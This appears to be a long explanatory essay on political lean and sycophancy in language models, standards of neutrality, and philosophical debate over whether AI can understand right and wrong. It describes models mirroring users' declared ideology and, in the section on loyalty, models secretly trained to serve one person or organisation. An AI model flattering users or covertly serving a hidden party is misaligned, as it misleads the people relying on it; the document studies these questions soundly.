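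OpenAI objected that the developer interface does not show what people experience in ChatGPT. This is a fair point about what most voters read, but the model still leans to one side. A model can refuse to answer in the app and still have a strong preference, much as a civil servant may keep quiet at work about how she votes.

However, the percentages do not measure how strong the preference is. If a model gives the Democrat a 55 percent probability in every race and the software always picks the likelier name, the model will recommend Democrats 100 percent of the time. The two studies also used different scales, because the political center in Sweden differs from the center in the United States.

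In the American results, Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment. This looks more like a judgement than a habit, and a loyal Republican voter who objected to such conduct might do the same. Grok may also have simply followed its sources' coverage of those candidates. According to IBTimes UK, ChatGPT searched more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Part of the lean may therefore come from what a model searches for, before it compares any candidates.

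### Which values come out on top?

A side can also be a moral outlook rather than a political party. *The Morality of Probability* (O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues, 2025) tested six American and Chinese models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, for preferences among moral outlooks. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 18 dilemmas in short, medium and long versions. Each dilemma had five possible outcomes, one for each of five outlooks. The models scored every outcome from 0 to 100 and ranked the five, ten times over.

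| Outlook | What it puts first | Average score for the ready-made outcomes | Fit of the models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Relationships and empathy | 88.6 | 72.5 |
| Virtue | Good character | 87.7 | 60.5 |
| Utilitarian | The greatest happiness of the greatest number | 85.5 | 77.0 |
| Deontological | Universal moral duties | 81.5 | 61.8 |
| Libertarian | Self-ownership, property and freedom from interference | 61.0 | 39.4 |

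The last column comes from a separate task, in which the models wrote the outcome they considered most moral and rated how well it fitted each outlook. Libertarian outcomes came last in the scores, the rankings and the models' own answers, but the outlook in first place varied between these measures. Three models gave care the highest average score but ranked the utilitarian outcome first more often. Both can be true, because an outcome that scores 95, 95 and 50 in three dilemmas can rank first in two of them and still have a lower average than one that scores 88 every time.

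The models' tendency to disfavor libertarian outcomes held up better across formats than any preference for care. It still varied by topic, with an average libertarian score of about 52 in dilemmas about economics and 66 in those about national security. O'Doherty and colleagues found very high agreement between repeated runs, but repeating a question tests only for random variation, and a model could misread the question the same way each time.

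Claude helped write the outcomes, which is a more serious worry. If it made the libertarian ones sound harsh, the low scores might reflect its wording. The models' own answers reduce this concern because Claude didn't write them, but their style may come from how people trained the models.

### Moving to the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Training on human ratings is a possible cause, since raters may prefer answers that agree with them.

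In a 2026 study set in Brazilian politics, a large set of models moved systematically towards whichever ideology, left or right, the user had declared. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which describes the study, calls this "ideological mimicry". In OpenAI's own test, amplifying the user's charged language was one of the three most common forms of bias. The lean in these cases disappeared or weakened when the user's views changed.

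A model can both lean towards one side and be sycophantic, and it helps to measure the two separately. On an invented scale from −10, entirely for the tenant, to +10, entirely for the landlord, a model might score +2 when it knows nothing about the user, −3 when the user says she is a tenant, and +7 when the user says he is a landlord. The lean is the average of the last two scores, (−3 + 7) / 2 = 2. The sycophancy is half the distance between them, (7 + 3) / 2 = 5. A researcher who never mentions a user will report a slight bias towards landlords, but the tenant will think the model is on her side.

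A model can shift towards the user without flattering them. If a landlord asks for help with a letter, the model should give his best arguments, and a user who makes a good point should sometimes change the model's answer. A shift is suspicious when the user supplies only an identity or an opinion and the model's verdict changes anyway. A model that does this has no settled position on the carpet dispute, and at most a settled habit of supporting whoever is typing.

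### What could neutrality mean?

If a lean is a defect, there should be a standard it departs from. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that complete political neutrality is impossible. A moderate view is a political position, and silence isn't neutral either, since doing nothing tends to favour whoever is already stronger. There are also technical obstacles. People with views of their own select the training data and rate the answers, and because outputs vary at random, a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased reply.

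The argument is convincing against neutrality about everything at once, but weaker against neutrality between particular parties. A football referee can be neutral between two teams without being neutral about the offside rule. Fisher and colleagues grant something similar, that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept certain values, such as tolerance. They also think neutrality comes in degrees, and list eight ways to approximate it. The examples in the table are invented.

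| Approximation | What happens with the carpet question | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It explains what a deposit is | The user still has no answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents both formulas with the reasons for each | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It says 800 dollars and adds that this favours landlords | A warning doesn't remove the influence |
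| Uniform neutrality | It gives landlords and tenants the same answer | It ignores personal circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | It supports landlords when they ask and tenants when they ask | It reinforces what users already think |
| System transparency | The maker publishes the model's general lean | The lean remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leans | People may find the contradictions confusing |

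Uniform and reflective neutrality are close to opposites. The sycophantic model in the invented example does well by the reflective standard, because it gives each party an ally. Courts work somewhat like this when each side has its own barrister, but people in court know that the other barrister exists, and there is a judge. A tenant who asks a chatbot at home may mistake its support for an impartial opinion.

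Balance can also be a fault, depending on which questions are considered open. Fisher and colleagues tested several models current in early 2025 and judged that questions about universal human rights deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69 percent of those questions. The researchers did want several viewpoints on ordinary political opinions, and GPT-4o supplied them 99 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 percent of its answers.

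### An example of equal approval

Stray's "maximum equal approval" makes neutrality measurable. Under this standard, people on each side approve of an answer at the same rate. Researchers would show an answer to people on both sides and ask, "does it fairly represent your view, among others?" rather than whether they agree with it. The figures below are invented.

| Answer about the carpet | Landlords who approve | Tenants who approve |
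|---|---|---|
| Full replacement only | 90% | 20% |
| Remaining value only | 25% | 85% |
| Both formulas, in one sentence each | 60% | 60% |
| Both formulas, with the reasons for each | 75% | 65% |
| A refusal to answer | 10% | 10% |

Both sides approve of the refusal equally, but at a very low rate. Of the answers with equal approval, the third has the highest, at 60 percent. If there were nine tenants for every landlord and we gave each person equal weight, "remaining value only" would win with 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 25 = 79 percent. Stray instead gives each side equal weight, whatever its size, which protects the landlords.

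Landlords and tenants both approve of the fourth answer more than of the third, but strict equality rules it out because their approval rates, 75 and 65 percent, differ. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. This looser rule maximises the lower of the two approval rates, while the strict rule maximises approval only among answers where the rates are equal. The fourth answer wins under the looser rule, since at least 65 percent of each side approves. The looser rule seems better here, because nobody gains from choosing an answer that both sides like less.

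The apparently simpler standard that a model should never change anyone's mind would require it to hold back good arguments whenever they might persuade someone. In an early 2024 experiment that Stray describes, conversations with several models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A company could train a model until this effect disappeared, but Stray thinks what matters is whether people changed their minds because of good arguments or because the model left something out.

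Stray's own standard requires someone to decide who the sides are, and he would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people. Even the best answer can get low approval, because partisans in a bitter dispute tend to see even careful coverage as biased. Stray suggests that the best answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20 percent approval from each side.

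### Loyalty to one person or organisation

A different concern is that someone could train a model to favour a particular person or organisation without telling its users. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* defines such a loyalty by whom it serves, which may be an individual, a company or the holder of an office. It distinguishes loyalty from sharing someone's values. If a politician cares about animal welfare, a model that also cares about animals will help her cause without being loyal to her. A loyal model would promote animal welfare because she wants it, and would stop if she changed her mind.

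To be loyal in this sense, a model must represent the person, estimate what she wants and have a goal that depends on that estimate. It does not seem to need gratitude, affection or a belief that she deserves to win, which people often expect of a loyal friend. This kind of loyalty therefore counts as pursuing a party's interest but not as commitment. The goal is still more complicated than "recover 800 dollars", because her instructions, values and long-term interests can conflict, and the model needs some way of deciding which to serve. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* also counts weaker forms of loyalty, such as working harder on her requests or trusting her word too readily, and a model could do either without a general goal of advancing her interests.

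## What does understanding right and wrong require, and must it be felt?

A barrister can argue the landlord's case without asking whether the landlord is right. The housing adviser, who supports him because she thinks he is right, has to understand what makes a charge fair or unfair. The everyday argument about algorithms starts from the premise that no program understands such things. Whether that is true depends on what understanding right and wrong requires, and philosophers disagree most sharply about whether it requires feeling.

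### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

Suppose a new clerk asks an experienced colleague whether it would be wrong to charge the tenant 800 dollars for a four-year-old carpet. The colleague, whose judgement is reliable, says yes. The clerk now knows that the charge is wrong, much as she might know from a plumber that a boiler is unsafe. But she can't tell the landlord why, and she will have to ask again when a similar question comes up about curtains.

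In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills described what the clerk lacks. She lists six abilities that go with understanding why something is so, and Semler uses the list as a definition of moral understanding. The examples below are invented and assume that remaining value is the fair measure.

| Ability | The clerk who has it |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | She follows when her colleague says that half the carpet's life was over |
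| Explain it in her own words | She tells the landlord that he would get a new carpet for a half-used one |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hearing only that the landlord lost 400 dollars, she concludes that charging 800 is wrong |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Hearing that the curtains were nearly worn out, she concludes that the tenant shouldn't pay for new ones |
| Find the reason, given the conclusion | Hearing only that the charge is wrong, she works out that the carpet's age is the reason |
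| Find a similar reason, given a similar conclusion | Hearing that the charge for the curtains is wrong, she works out why |

A clerk who had only memorised her colleague's explanation could repeat it but would not know what to do about the curtains. Hills thought the difference mattered for how people act as well as for what they know. If the clerk lowers the charge because her colleague says she should, she does the right thing, but the carpet's age is not her reason.

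Paulina Sliwa, another philosopher, objects that accounts like Hills's confuse having moral understanding with being able to put it into words. Someone may see at once that a joke has humiliated a guest but be unable to say what was wrong with it. Sliwa takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and she thinks emotional experience is one of several ways to gain it. Hills does not mention emotion in her list of six abilities.

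### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz, also a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that a being without feelings could not understand right and wrong. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, in which a zombie is a physical duplicate of a person that behaves exactly as the person does but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity and protect the weak, and they also insult and betray people, but they never feel pity or guilt.

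She grants that we can imagine such creatures. Hurricanes also do harm without feeling anything, so the zombies' effects on people don't make them moral agents. Véliz asks whether we can coherently think of them as moral agents, and she answers that we can't. She regards algorithms as partial real-life counterparts of the zombies, because they already take over some human decisions, such as whom to hire, and there is nothing it is like to be them. Her argument has roughly these steps:

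1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. Acting for a moral reason requires understanding why it matters, and caring about it.
3. A being that feels nothing can neither care about anything nor understand what it is to hurt someone.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

To reach the first step, Véliz considers eight meanings philosophers have given "autonomy", using a list by Nomy Arpaly, and rejects six. A tornado doesn't need human help, and a chess computer "thinks" independently of people, but neither is a candidate for moral agency. A right to run one's own life presupposes moral agency, so it can't define it. Living up to a heroic ideal is too much to ask of most competent adults. Someone who imitates others against her own convictions is inauthentic, and someone who loses his temper may not recognise himself in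 what he did, but both are still moral agents.

Véliz thinks self-government requires reasons-responsiveness, which is the capacity to recognise considerations as reasons and change one's conduct accordingly. She thinks algorithms have neither. She imagines a robot that offers to carry groceries for someone struggling with them. In her view, the person's struggle merely triggers an instruction and is not a reason for the robot, because the robot has no desire to relieve aching arms and no idea what they feel like.

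Her real example is the advertising of for-profit colleges in the United States. These colleges charge high fees, and she reports that their diplomas leave people no better off in the job market than if they had never gone to college. To find customers, algorithms look for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, or whose searches suggest that they worry about post-traumatic stress. Unlike the algorithm, a human recruiter could wonder whether it is right to prey on such people, and could resign.

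The example describes that software well, but it doesn't show that the software fails to object because it lacks feeling. A program that predicts who will click on an advertisement contains no information about what a diploma is worth or what debt does to a family, and that missing information would explain the failure equally well. Véliz also writes that we can programme an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. That was a fair description of most software in 2021, but people now change what a language model does by giving it reasons in plain words. Whether the model responds to the reasons or only to the words is disputed.

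### Must you have felt pain to understand why hurting is wrong?

The third step of Véliz's argument combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about caring. For the first, she imagines a woman asking a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks some experience of pleasure and pain is necessary, though not of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. This experience gives people what she calls an "internal moral lab", in which they imagine what an act would do to someone, flinch, and decide against it.

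In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared twelve people born unable to feel physical pain with people who had ordinary sensitivity. The patients judged other people's pain from facial expressions about as well as the comparison group, and gave similar ratings to painful situations described in words. But they gave lower ratings to video clips of painful events in which the victim showed no visible or audible sign of pain. Their estimates also depended strongly on how much emotional empathy they had. People can evidently recognise pain without ever having felt it in their bodies. But these patients do feel fear and grief, which may help them understand other people's pain, so the study does not support the idea that a being without any feelings would recognise pain as well.

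The claim about caring comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. If Hume was right, a zombie could believe that stepping on feet is wrong and remain indifferent. Véliz writes that for an AI without feelings, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

### Véliz's replies to objections

A functionalist about morality would say that being a moral agent is just acting like one, so a machine that responded well to criticism and avoided harm would qualify. Véliz replies that engineers may never build such a machine, because no set of instructions can capture morality. A program that must never make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Programmers can add an exception for vaccinations, but the next unforeseen case will need another. This argument is persuasive against lists of rules, but it has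 little to do with feeling, because a machine with feelings could still follow a crude rulebook and one without them might learn from examples instead.

She is more worried that people who blame algorithms will excuse the makers. Locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, since freedom means nothing to it. Her worry is a reason to be careful about assigning blame, but it can't show that a machine is not a moral agent. Similarly, evidence that letting children off lightly encouraged careless parenting wouldn't show what children understand.

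Another objection is that algorithms lack moral agency only because they aren't intelligent enough yet. Véliz answers with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might therefore care nothing about anyone's welfare. But the thesis also allows a brilliant machine whose final goal is other people's welfare, so the dispute is then whether having such a goal requires feeling. Véliz thinks it does. She regards researchers' claim that an AI would develop "drives" to protect itself or gather resources as a figure of speech, because the machine feels no pull towards anything.

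She admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but adds that she cannot prove it of rocks either. Her argument allows for artificial moral agents in the future. If a machine became sentient, which she suspects would require some kind of body, it could develop values of its own.

### Semler's robot

Jen Semler, who wrote her Oxford doctoral thesis under Véliz and Hills, disagrees with Véliz about whether moral agency requires feeling. Semler imagines philosophers and engineers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. It can still have access consciousness, which means that information in one part of the system is available for memory, reasoning and other uses. Semler asks whether the robot would lack anything that moral agency requires, and considers four capacities.

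On the standard theory of action, a robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions to act. Semler argues that these often don't feel like anything. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country packs her passport for a trip to Zurich without experiencing the belief. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard usually feels no longing for it. Desire is the hardest case for Semler, because the teacher wants the marker in order to share her knowledge, and this chain of desires may end in something she wants because it feels good. Semler replies that even if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect of the desire and so can't be part of it.

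**Moral concepts.** Toddlers act, but they aren't moral agents, because they lack concepts such as wrongness. Semler holds that having a concept roughly means being able to use it correctly, including in new combinations, so people who have never touched sandpaper can have the concept of it. Pain is a harder example, but we usually think about other people's pain without feeling it. We know that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. The robot could know all this too.

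The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares moral emotions to colour vision. A blind woman with a device that measures the frequency of light could sort objects by colour, but he thinks she couldn't fully grasp why some colours calm people, since the calming effect depends on how they look. Semler answers that she can learn that blue calms people, and even study the mechanism in the brain, so it would be too strict to say that she has no concept of blue.

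Semler divides **responsiveness to moral reasons** into three parts, and illustrates two of them with a man whose shorter route home would injure a bystander. He has to notice the injury and count it as a reason against going that way. The third part is control, which means that a person can change their decision because of a reason, and would decide differently if the reasons were different. A person can have one part without another. For example, someone may know that pain counts against an act but be bad at reading faces.

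Véliz holds that an agent can change course for a reason only if it feels moved by that reason. Semler agrees that people often decide by such feelings, but points out that they also decide against their feelings, and that fear or self-interest can make them decide badly. She thinks that if we learned someone had made a series of sensible and flexible moral decisions uninfluenced by feelings, we would still call that person responsive to reasons.

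The six abilities in Hills's account of moral understanding are abilities to reason, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires experience. She also argues that people's own experience helps them less than they suppose. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what depression is like. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one. We don't know what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

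Semler acknowledges that everyone in these examples feels something. Véliz can say that people start from a basic acquaintance with pain and pleasure and build their moral understanding from there. Semler replies that Véliz would have to explain how so little experience could enable someone to understand the rest of morality.

One possible explanation uses Hills's own distinction. People who have been in pain can tell from experience that it is bad. A robot that has never felt anything knows only that people call pain bad and try to avoid it. It could explain that a particular act is wrong because it causes pain, but it would be taking other people's word that pain is bad, as the new clerk does with the charge. Semler could answer that everyone runs out of explanations at some point, and that a person asked why pain is bad can't say much more than that it hurts. Even so, the person seems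 to have evidence that the robot lacks.

This explanation would not cover all of morality. A person may not need to have suffered to understand why a tenant shouldn't pay for four years of wear that would have happened anyway. A robot might therefore understand unfair charges quite well and still have to rely on others' word that torture is wrong.

### Motivation and "true" moral agency

The robot might understand everything and still do nothing about it. Semler replies that it could want other people to be well off. She points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If people sometimes help because helping is right, or for another person's sake, then pleasant feelings are not their only possible motive. She adds that the robot might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, since satisfying them would bring it no enjoyment.

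This argument is incomplete. A father who runs into the road after his child isn't looking for a pleasant feeling, but his terror may be what makes him run. So people can act for someone else's sake and still be moved by feeling. To show that a being without feelings could be moved to act, Semler also needs the claim that desires are defined by what they do, whether or not anyone feels them. She defends that claim, and many philosophers accept it, but followers of Hume who think of desires as felt will not.

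Critics may also say that Semler has lowered the standard for moral agency to fit something that falls short of it. She answers that they have to explain why only conscious intentional actions should count, and that they risk disqualifying much of what people do without thinking, such as catching a stranger who stumbles. That risk doesn't apply to Véliz, who requires a moral agent to be *able* to feel but not to feel something with every act. Semler likewise distinguishes having the capacity for moral agency from exercising it.

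Semler accepts that her argument will not convince supporters of theories of responsibility built around emotions such as resentment and guilt. She thinks it shifts the burden of proof to those who believe that moral agency requires consciousness. Véliz puts the burden on anyone who thinks that algorithms are sentient. These demands are compatible, since someone could reasonably doubt both that algorithms feel and that moral agents need to feel.

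Véliz and Semler reach the same verdict on the systems that existed when they wrote, but they disagree about what engineers would have to add. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and so do not act intentionally, and that they lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons.

### A sense of justice without sentience

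The political philosopher John Rawls held that two "moral powers" make someone a full and equal member of society: a sense of justice, and a capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of what makes one's life go well. In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar (2026) argue that neither power requires sentience.

Rawls defined a sense of justice as the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them, and act *from* them, not merely in accordance with them. The understanding he had in mind was modest, since he expected schools to teach it to everyone. It is harder to see how anyone could tell whether a system without feelings was acting from the principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore look at why Rawls included that requirement. He was worried about citizens who accept fair terms while they are weak and abandon them once they gain power. A society avoids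 this if its members stay committed to the terms when circumstances change. A system without feelings could have such a commitment, and researchers could test for it by putting the system in a majority and then in a minority to see whether it behaved the same way.

A sceptic may say that real understanding requires feeling, and that the machine only imitates it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar compare this to the rule that only sparkling wine from one region may be called champagne, and ask what "champagne understanding" would add to fair cooperation. Suppose machines had worked alongside people, kept to fair rules even when that put them at a disadvantage, and argued their case as well as anyone. People who then denied them any share of the proceeds because they lacked feelings could not justify those terms to the machines.

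But reliability alone does not show that someone acts from justice. A woman who treats everyone fairly all her life, only because she fears hell, may be as dependable as a just person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that researchers could look inside a model to see whether the principles of justice actually influence its choices. But these principles also influence the frightened woman's choices, because she treats them as orders she dares not disobey. We would still need to know what role the principles play in the model's choices, which brings back the dispute about reasons.

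Their argument is also narrower than Semler's. They want a standard for political membership that people can share even if they disagree about the nature of the mind. If Véliz is right that moral understanding must be felt, they can reply that politics doesn't require felt understanding. They do not claim that any existing system has the two moral powers, and they think developers would probably have to design and train future systems deliberately to have them.

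### Psychopaths

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and persistent antisocial behaviour. Véliz uses it to show that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Psychopaths are often as intelligent as anyone else and can report what others think is wrong, but they have no moral convictions of their own. They feel pleasure and pain, which is consistent with her view because she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency. She also cites evidence that the more pain psychopaths can tolerate, the more callous they tend to be.

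Psychologists have tested whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most young children say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with permission. In a 1995 study, James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders questions of this kind. The psychopaths drew no clear distinction between the two kinds of act, and they were less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong. Surprisingly, they said that talking would be wrong even with permission, rather than that hitting would be fine with it. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show that they had learned the rules.

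Offenders who call every act wrong may be hiding what they know about morality. In a 2012 study of 109 imprisoned offenders, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl therefore told participants in advance how many of the listed acts were moral wrongs, so calling everything wrong no longer helped. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well participants did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, who showed the same pattern of judgement as other offenders and people without a criminal record. All three groups thought it less acceptable to sacrifice someone by direct physical force than at a distance.

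These later studies are small or indirect, but they weaken the claim that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong. They don't show that psychopaths understand *why* acts are wrong, since sorting acts correctly is closer to what the new clerk can do after asking her colleague. Blair's finding about the victim's suffering concerns reasons, so it bears more directly on Hills's abilities. If better studies found that psychopaths had all six abilities, it would be hard to maintain that moral understanding requires moral emotions, though Véliz could still say that caring requires them.

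Psychopaths raise a doubt about another of Semler's premises, that cognitive empathy would be enough for her robot. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what other people feel, and many psychopaths are good at this but don't share the feeling. If it goes with cruelty in psychopaths, one might expect the same in the robot. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their trouble may come from poor self-government rather than a lack of shared feeling. Psychopaths also want money, sex and status for themselves, desires that the robot's makers could leave out.

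### Corporations

People blame companies as well as individuals, although a company has no feelings. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, with views that can differ from those of their members. Suppose the letting agency has three directors and a rule to compensate a former tenant if it made a mistake and the mistake cost the tenant money. This case has the structure that List and Pettit use.

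| | Did the agency make a mistake? | Did the tenant lose money? | Should the agency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each director's are consistent. If the agency wants to be able to defend its decisions, it may let the directors vote only on the two reasons and accept the conclusion that follows from those votes. It then pays, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. In a sense, the judgement belongs to the agency but not to most of its directors, and the agency can give reasons for it.

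A French-language critique of Véliz uses groups to dispute her premise that moral agency requires sentience. We say that a philosophy department wants to attract good researchers, and this lets us predict its behaviour. We also judge universities and states morally, though they feel nothing. The critique concludes that if such groups can be moral agents, some algorithms may be too.

But the critique also holds that acting in conformity with a moral reason is enough, provided that a rational observer can interpret the act that way. A spreadsheet that shows 400 dollars conforms to the reasons for a fair charge, and Véliz and Semler disagree about what more it takes to act for those reasons. Companies also have people in them, and Director A may vote for compensation because she remembers being short of money herself. Semler mentions this difficulty and does not rest her case on corporations.

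Corporations are therefore a difficulty for one part of Véliz's view, that the moral agent *itself* must feel. She could say that only the people who make a group's decisions need to feel, but she would then have to say how much of the decision-making they must do. If a letting agency left every claim to software and employed people only to clean the office, those people would have feelings, but their feelings would not affect what tenants pay.

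### Animals that act from concern

In experiments from the early 1960s, Jules Masserman and colleagues taught rhesus monkeys to pull a chain for food. They then changed the setup so that pulling the chain also gave an electric shock to another monkey in full view. Most of the monkeys preferred to go hungry, and one stopped pulling for twelve days. They may have been concerned about the other monkey, or they may just have found its reactions unpleasant and wanted them to stop. The experiments don't clearly separate these two explanations.

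The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that some animals act for moral reasons. An animal that helps another out of concern responds to the other's distress, and distress is a good reason to help. The animal needn't be able to think about its motive or ask whether that motive is good. Rowlands calls such animals moral subjects rather than moral agents, because he doesn't think they are responsible for what they do.

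If Rowlands is right, acting for a moral reason doesn't require moral understanding in Hills's sense, since a monkey can't explain why shocking its neighbour is wrong or apply the explanation to a new case. That challenges a premise Véliz and Semler share, that a moral agent needs moral understanding. They can keep the premise by saying that Rowlands's animals are not responsible and so are not moral agents, which he accepts. Followers of Kant usually go further and deny that an animal acts for reasons if it can't step back from its impulses and ask whether to follow them.

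Semler's thesis distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. Someone might put a monkey that keeps shocking its neighbour to get food in the first group, although Semler doesn't count animals as moral agents.

The monkey is almost the reverse of Semler's robot, which can explain why an act is wrong but feels nothing about it. Having feelings would not necessarily give a program the understanding of right and wrong that some sceptics say it lacks without them. A program that suffered whenever a tenant was upset might notice sooner that something was wrong with the bill, but it could still be unable to say whether the fair charge was 400 dollars or 800. If it wanted only to stop the tenant's distress, it might charge nothing.

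## Do present AI systems understand right and wrong?

If you ask a current language model whether a tenant should pay 800 dollars for ruining a four-year-old carpet, it will probably answer that 800 is too much because half the carpet's life was over. That is a good answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached it. The answer may have depended on the carpet's age, or the model may have repeated a remark common on tenancy websites.

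*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, is about how to tell moral competence from moral performance. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, a university news site, 2026). "You can perform well but not understand," says Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who wrote the paper with researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities.

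This definition of competence does not mention feeling, so someone who thinks moral understanding requires feeling could call a machine competent and still deny that it understands. But competence is easier to test than a grasp of why something is wrong, because researchers can change the considerations and see whether the machine's answers change.

### Changing one fact at a time

Most published moral dilemmas, and the commentary on them, are in the text that models learn from. Haas and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as the possibility that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues propose writing new questions, including some designed to mislead a model that guesses what people want to hear. In one example, a man becomes the father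 of his own half-brother through artificial insemination. A model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases might treat this as incest, although nobody involved need have slept with a relative.

Models are also brittle, in that small changes to a question can greatly change the answer. Haas and colleagues mention research in which models gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions when asked to pick from a list instead of writing a short reply. They therefore want researchers to run each scenario in several wordings and formats.

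Some changes *should* make a difference, however. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week doesn't matter. The roadmap proposes questions with interchangeable details, some morally relevant and some not. The table shows how this could work for the carpet, assuming that remaining value is the fair measure and the charge before any change is therefore 400 dollars.

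| Change to the question | Fair charge in dollars |
|---|---|
| The carpet is seven years old | 100 |
| The landlord had already arranged to replace it a week later | About 2 |
| The tenant wrote on a Tuesday | 400 |
| The tenant has a different surname | 400 |

Researchers would have to report results separately for changes that should alter the answer and changes that should not, because a spreadsheet that always shows 800 dollars would pass every test of the second kind. A model that passed both kinds might still have learned a separate response to each detail, much as a programmer could add a cell for planned renovations. That explanation becomes less plausible if the model keeps passing as the changes become more varied and less familiar.

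The tester still has to decide which details are relevant, and that is itself a moral judgement. Haas and colleagues note that morality varies across domains and cultures, and suggest that the world may need to work together to develop tests for particular cultures. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that using one model to mark another's moral sensitivity is also circular, because researchers must already know that the marker is morally sensitive. The paper instead checks only whether a model picks out the same moral features when a morally irrelevant detail changes. People who disagree about how much it is fair to charge a tenant can still agree that the tenant's surname is irrelevant. But a model could pass this test even if it picked out the wrong features every time.

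May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He mainly criticizes people who credit models with moral expertise when no adequate test for it exists.

### People often prefer the model's explanation

Claims that AI systems have moral expertise come largely from experiments in which people rated moral explanations. These experiments measure how good the text seems to readers. Freire and colleagues warn that fluent text can give the impression of a mind behind it. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

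In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer from 68 philosophy students about the same act. The participants didn't know that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed it.

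For each of ten qualities, participants could score from −10, if they preferred GPT-4's passage in every pair, to +10, if they always preferred the student's. The average was −2.10 for agreement and −2.96 for intelligence. If nobody had chosen "no preference", −2.10 would mean that people agreed more with GPT-4 in about six pairs out of ten. They also judged that GPT-4's passages had a more virtuous and trustworthy author, but not a more compassionate one.

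The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair. 80 percent of the participants identified the computer's passage in more than half of the pairs, although the researchers had predicted that people wouldn't be able to tell. GPT-4's passages were somewhat longer, and participants often mentioned length and word choice as clues. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply in a peer-reviewed journal, attributes the high ratings to style too. If that is right, people may have judged the writer to be more virtuous partly because the writing was better.

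In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) first found that people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people. They then had 900 participants rate advice on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder reports that participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

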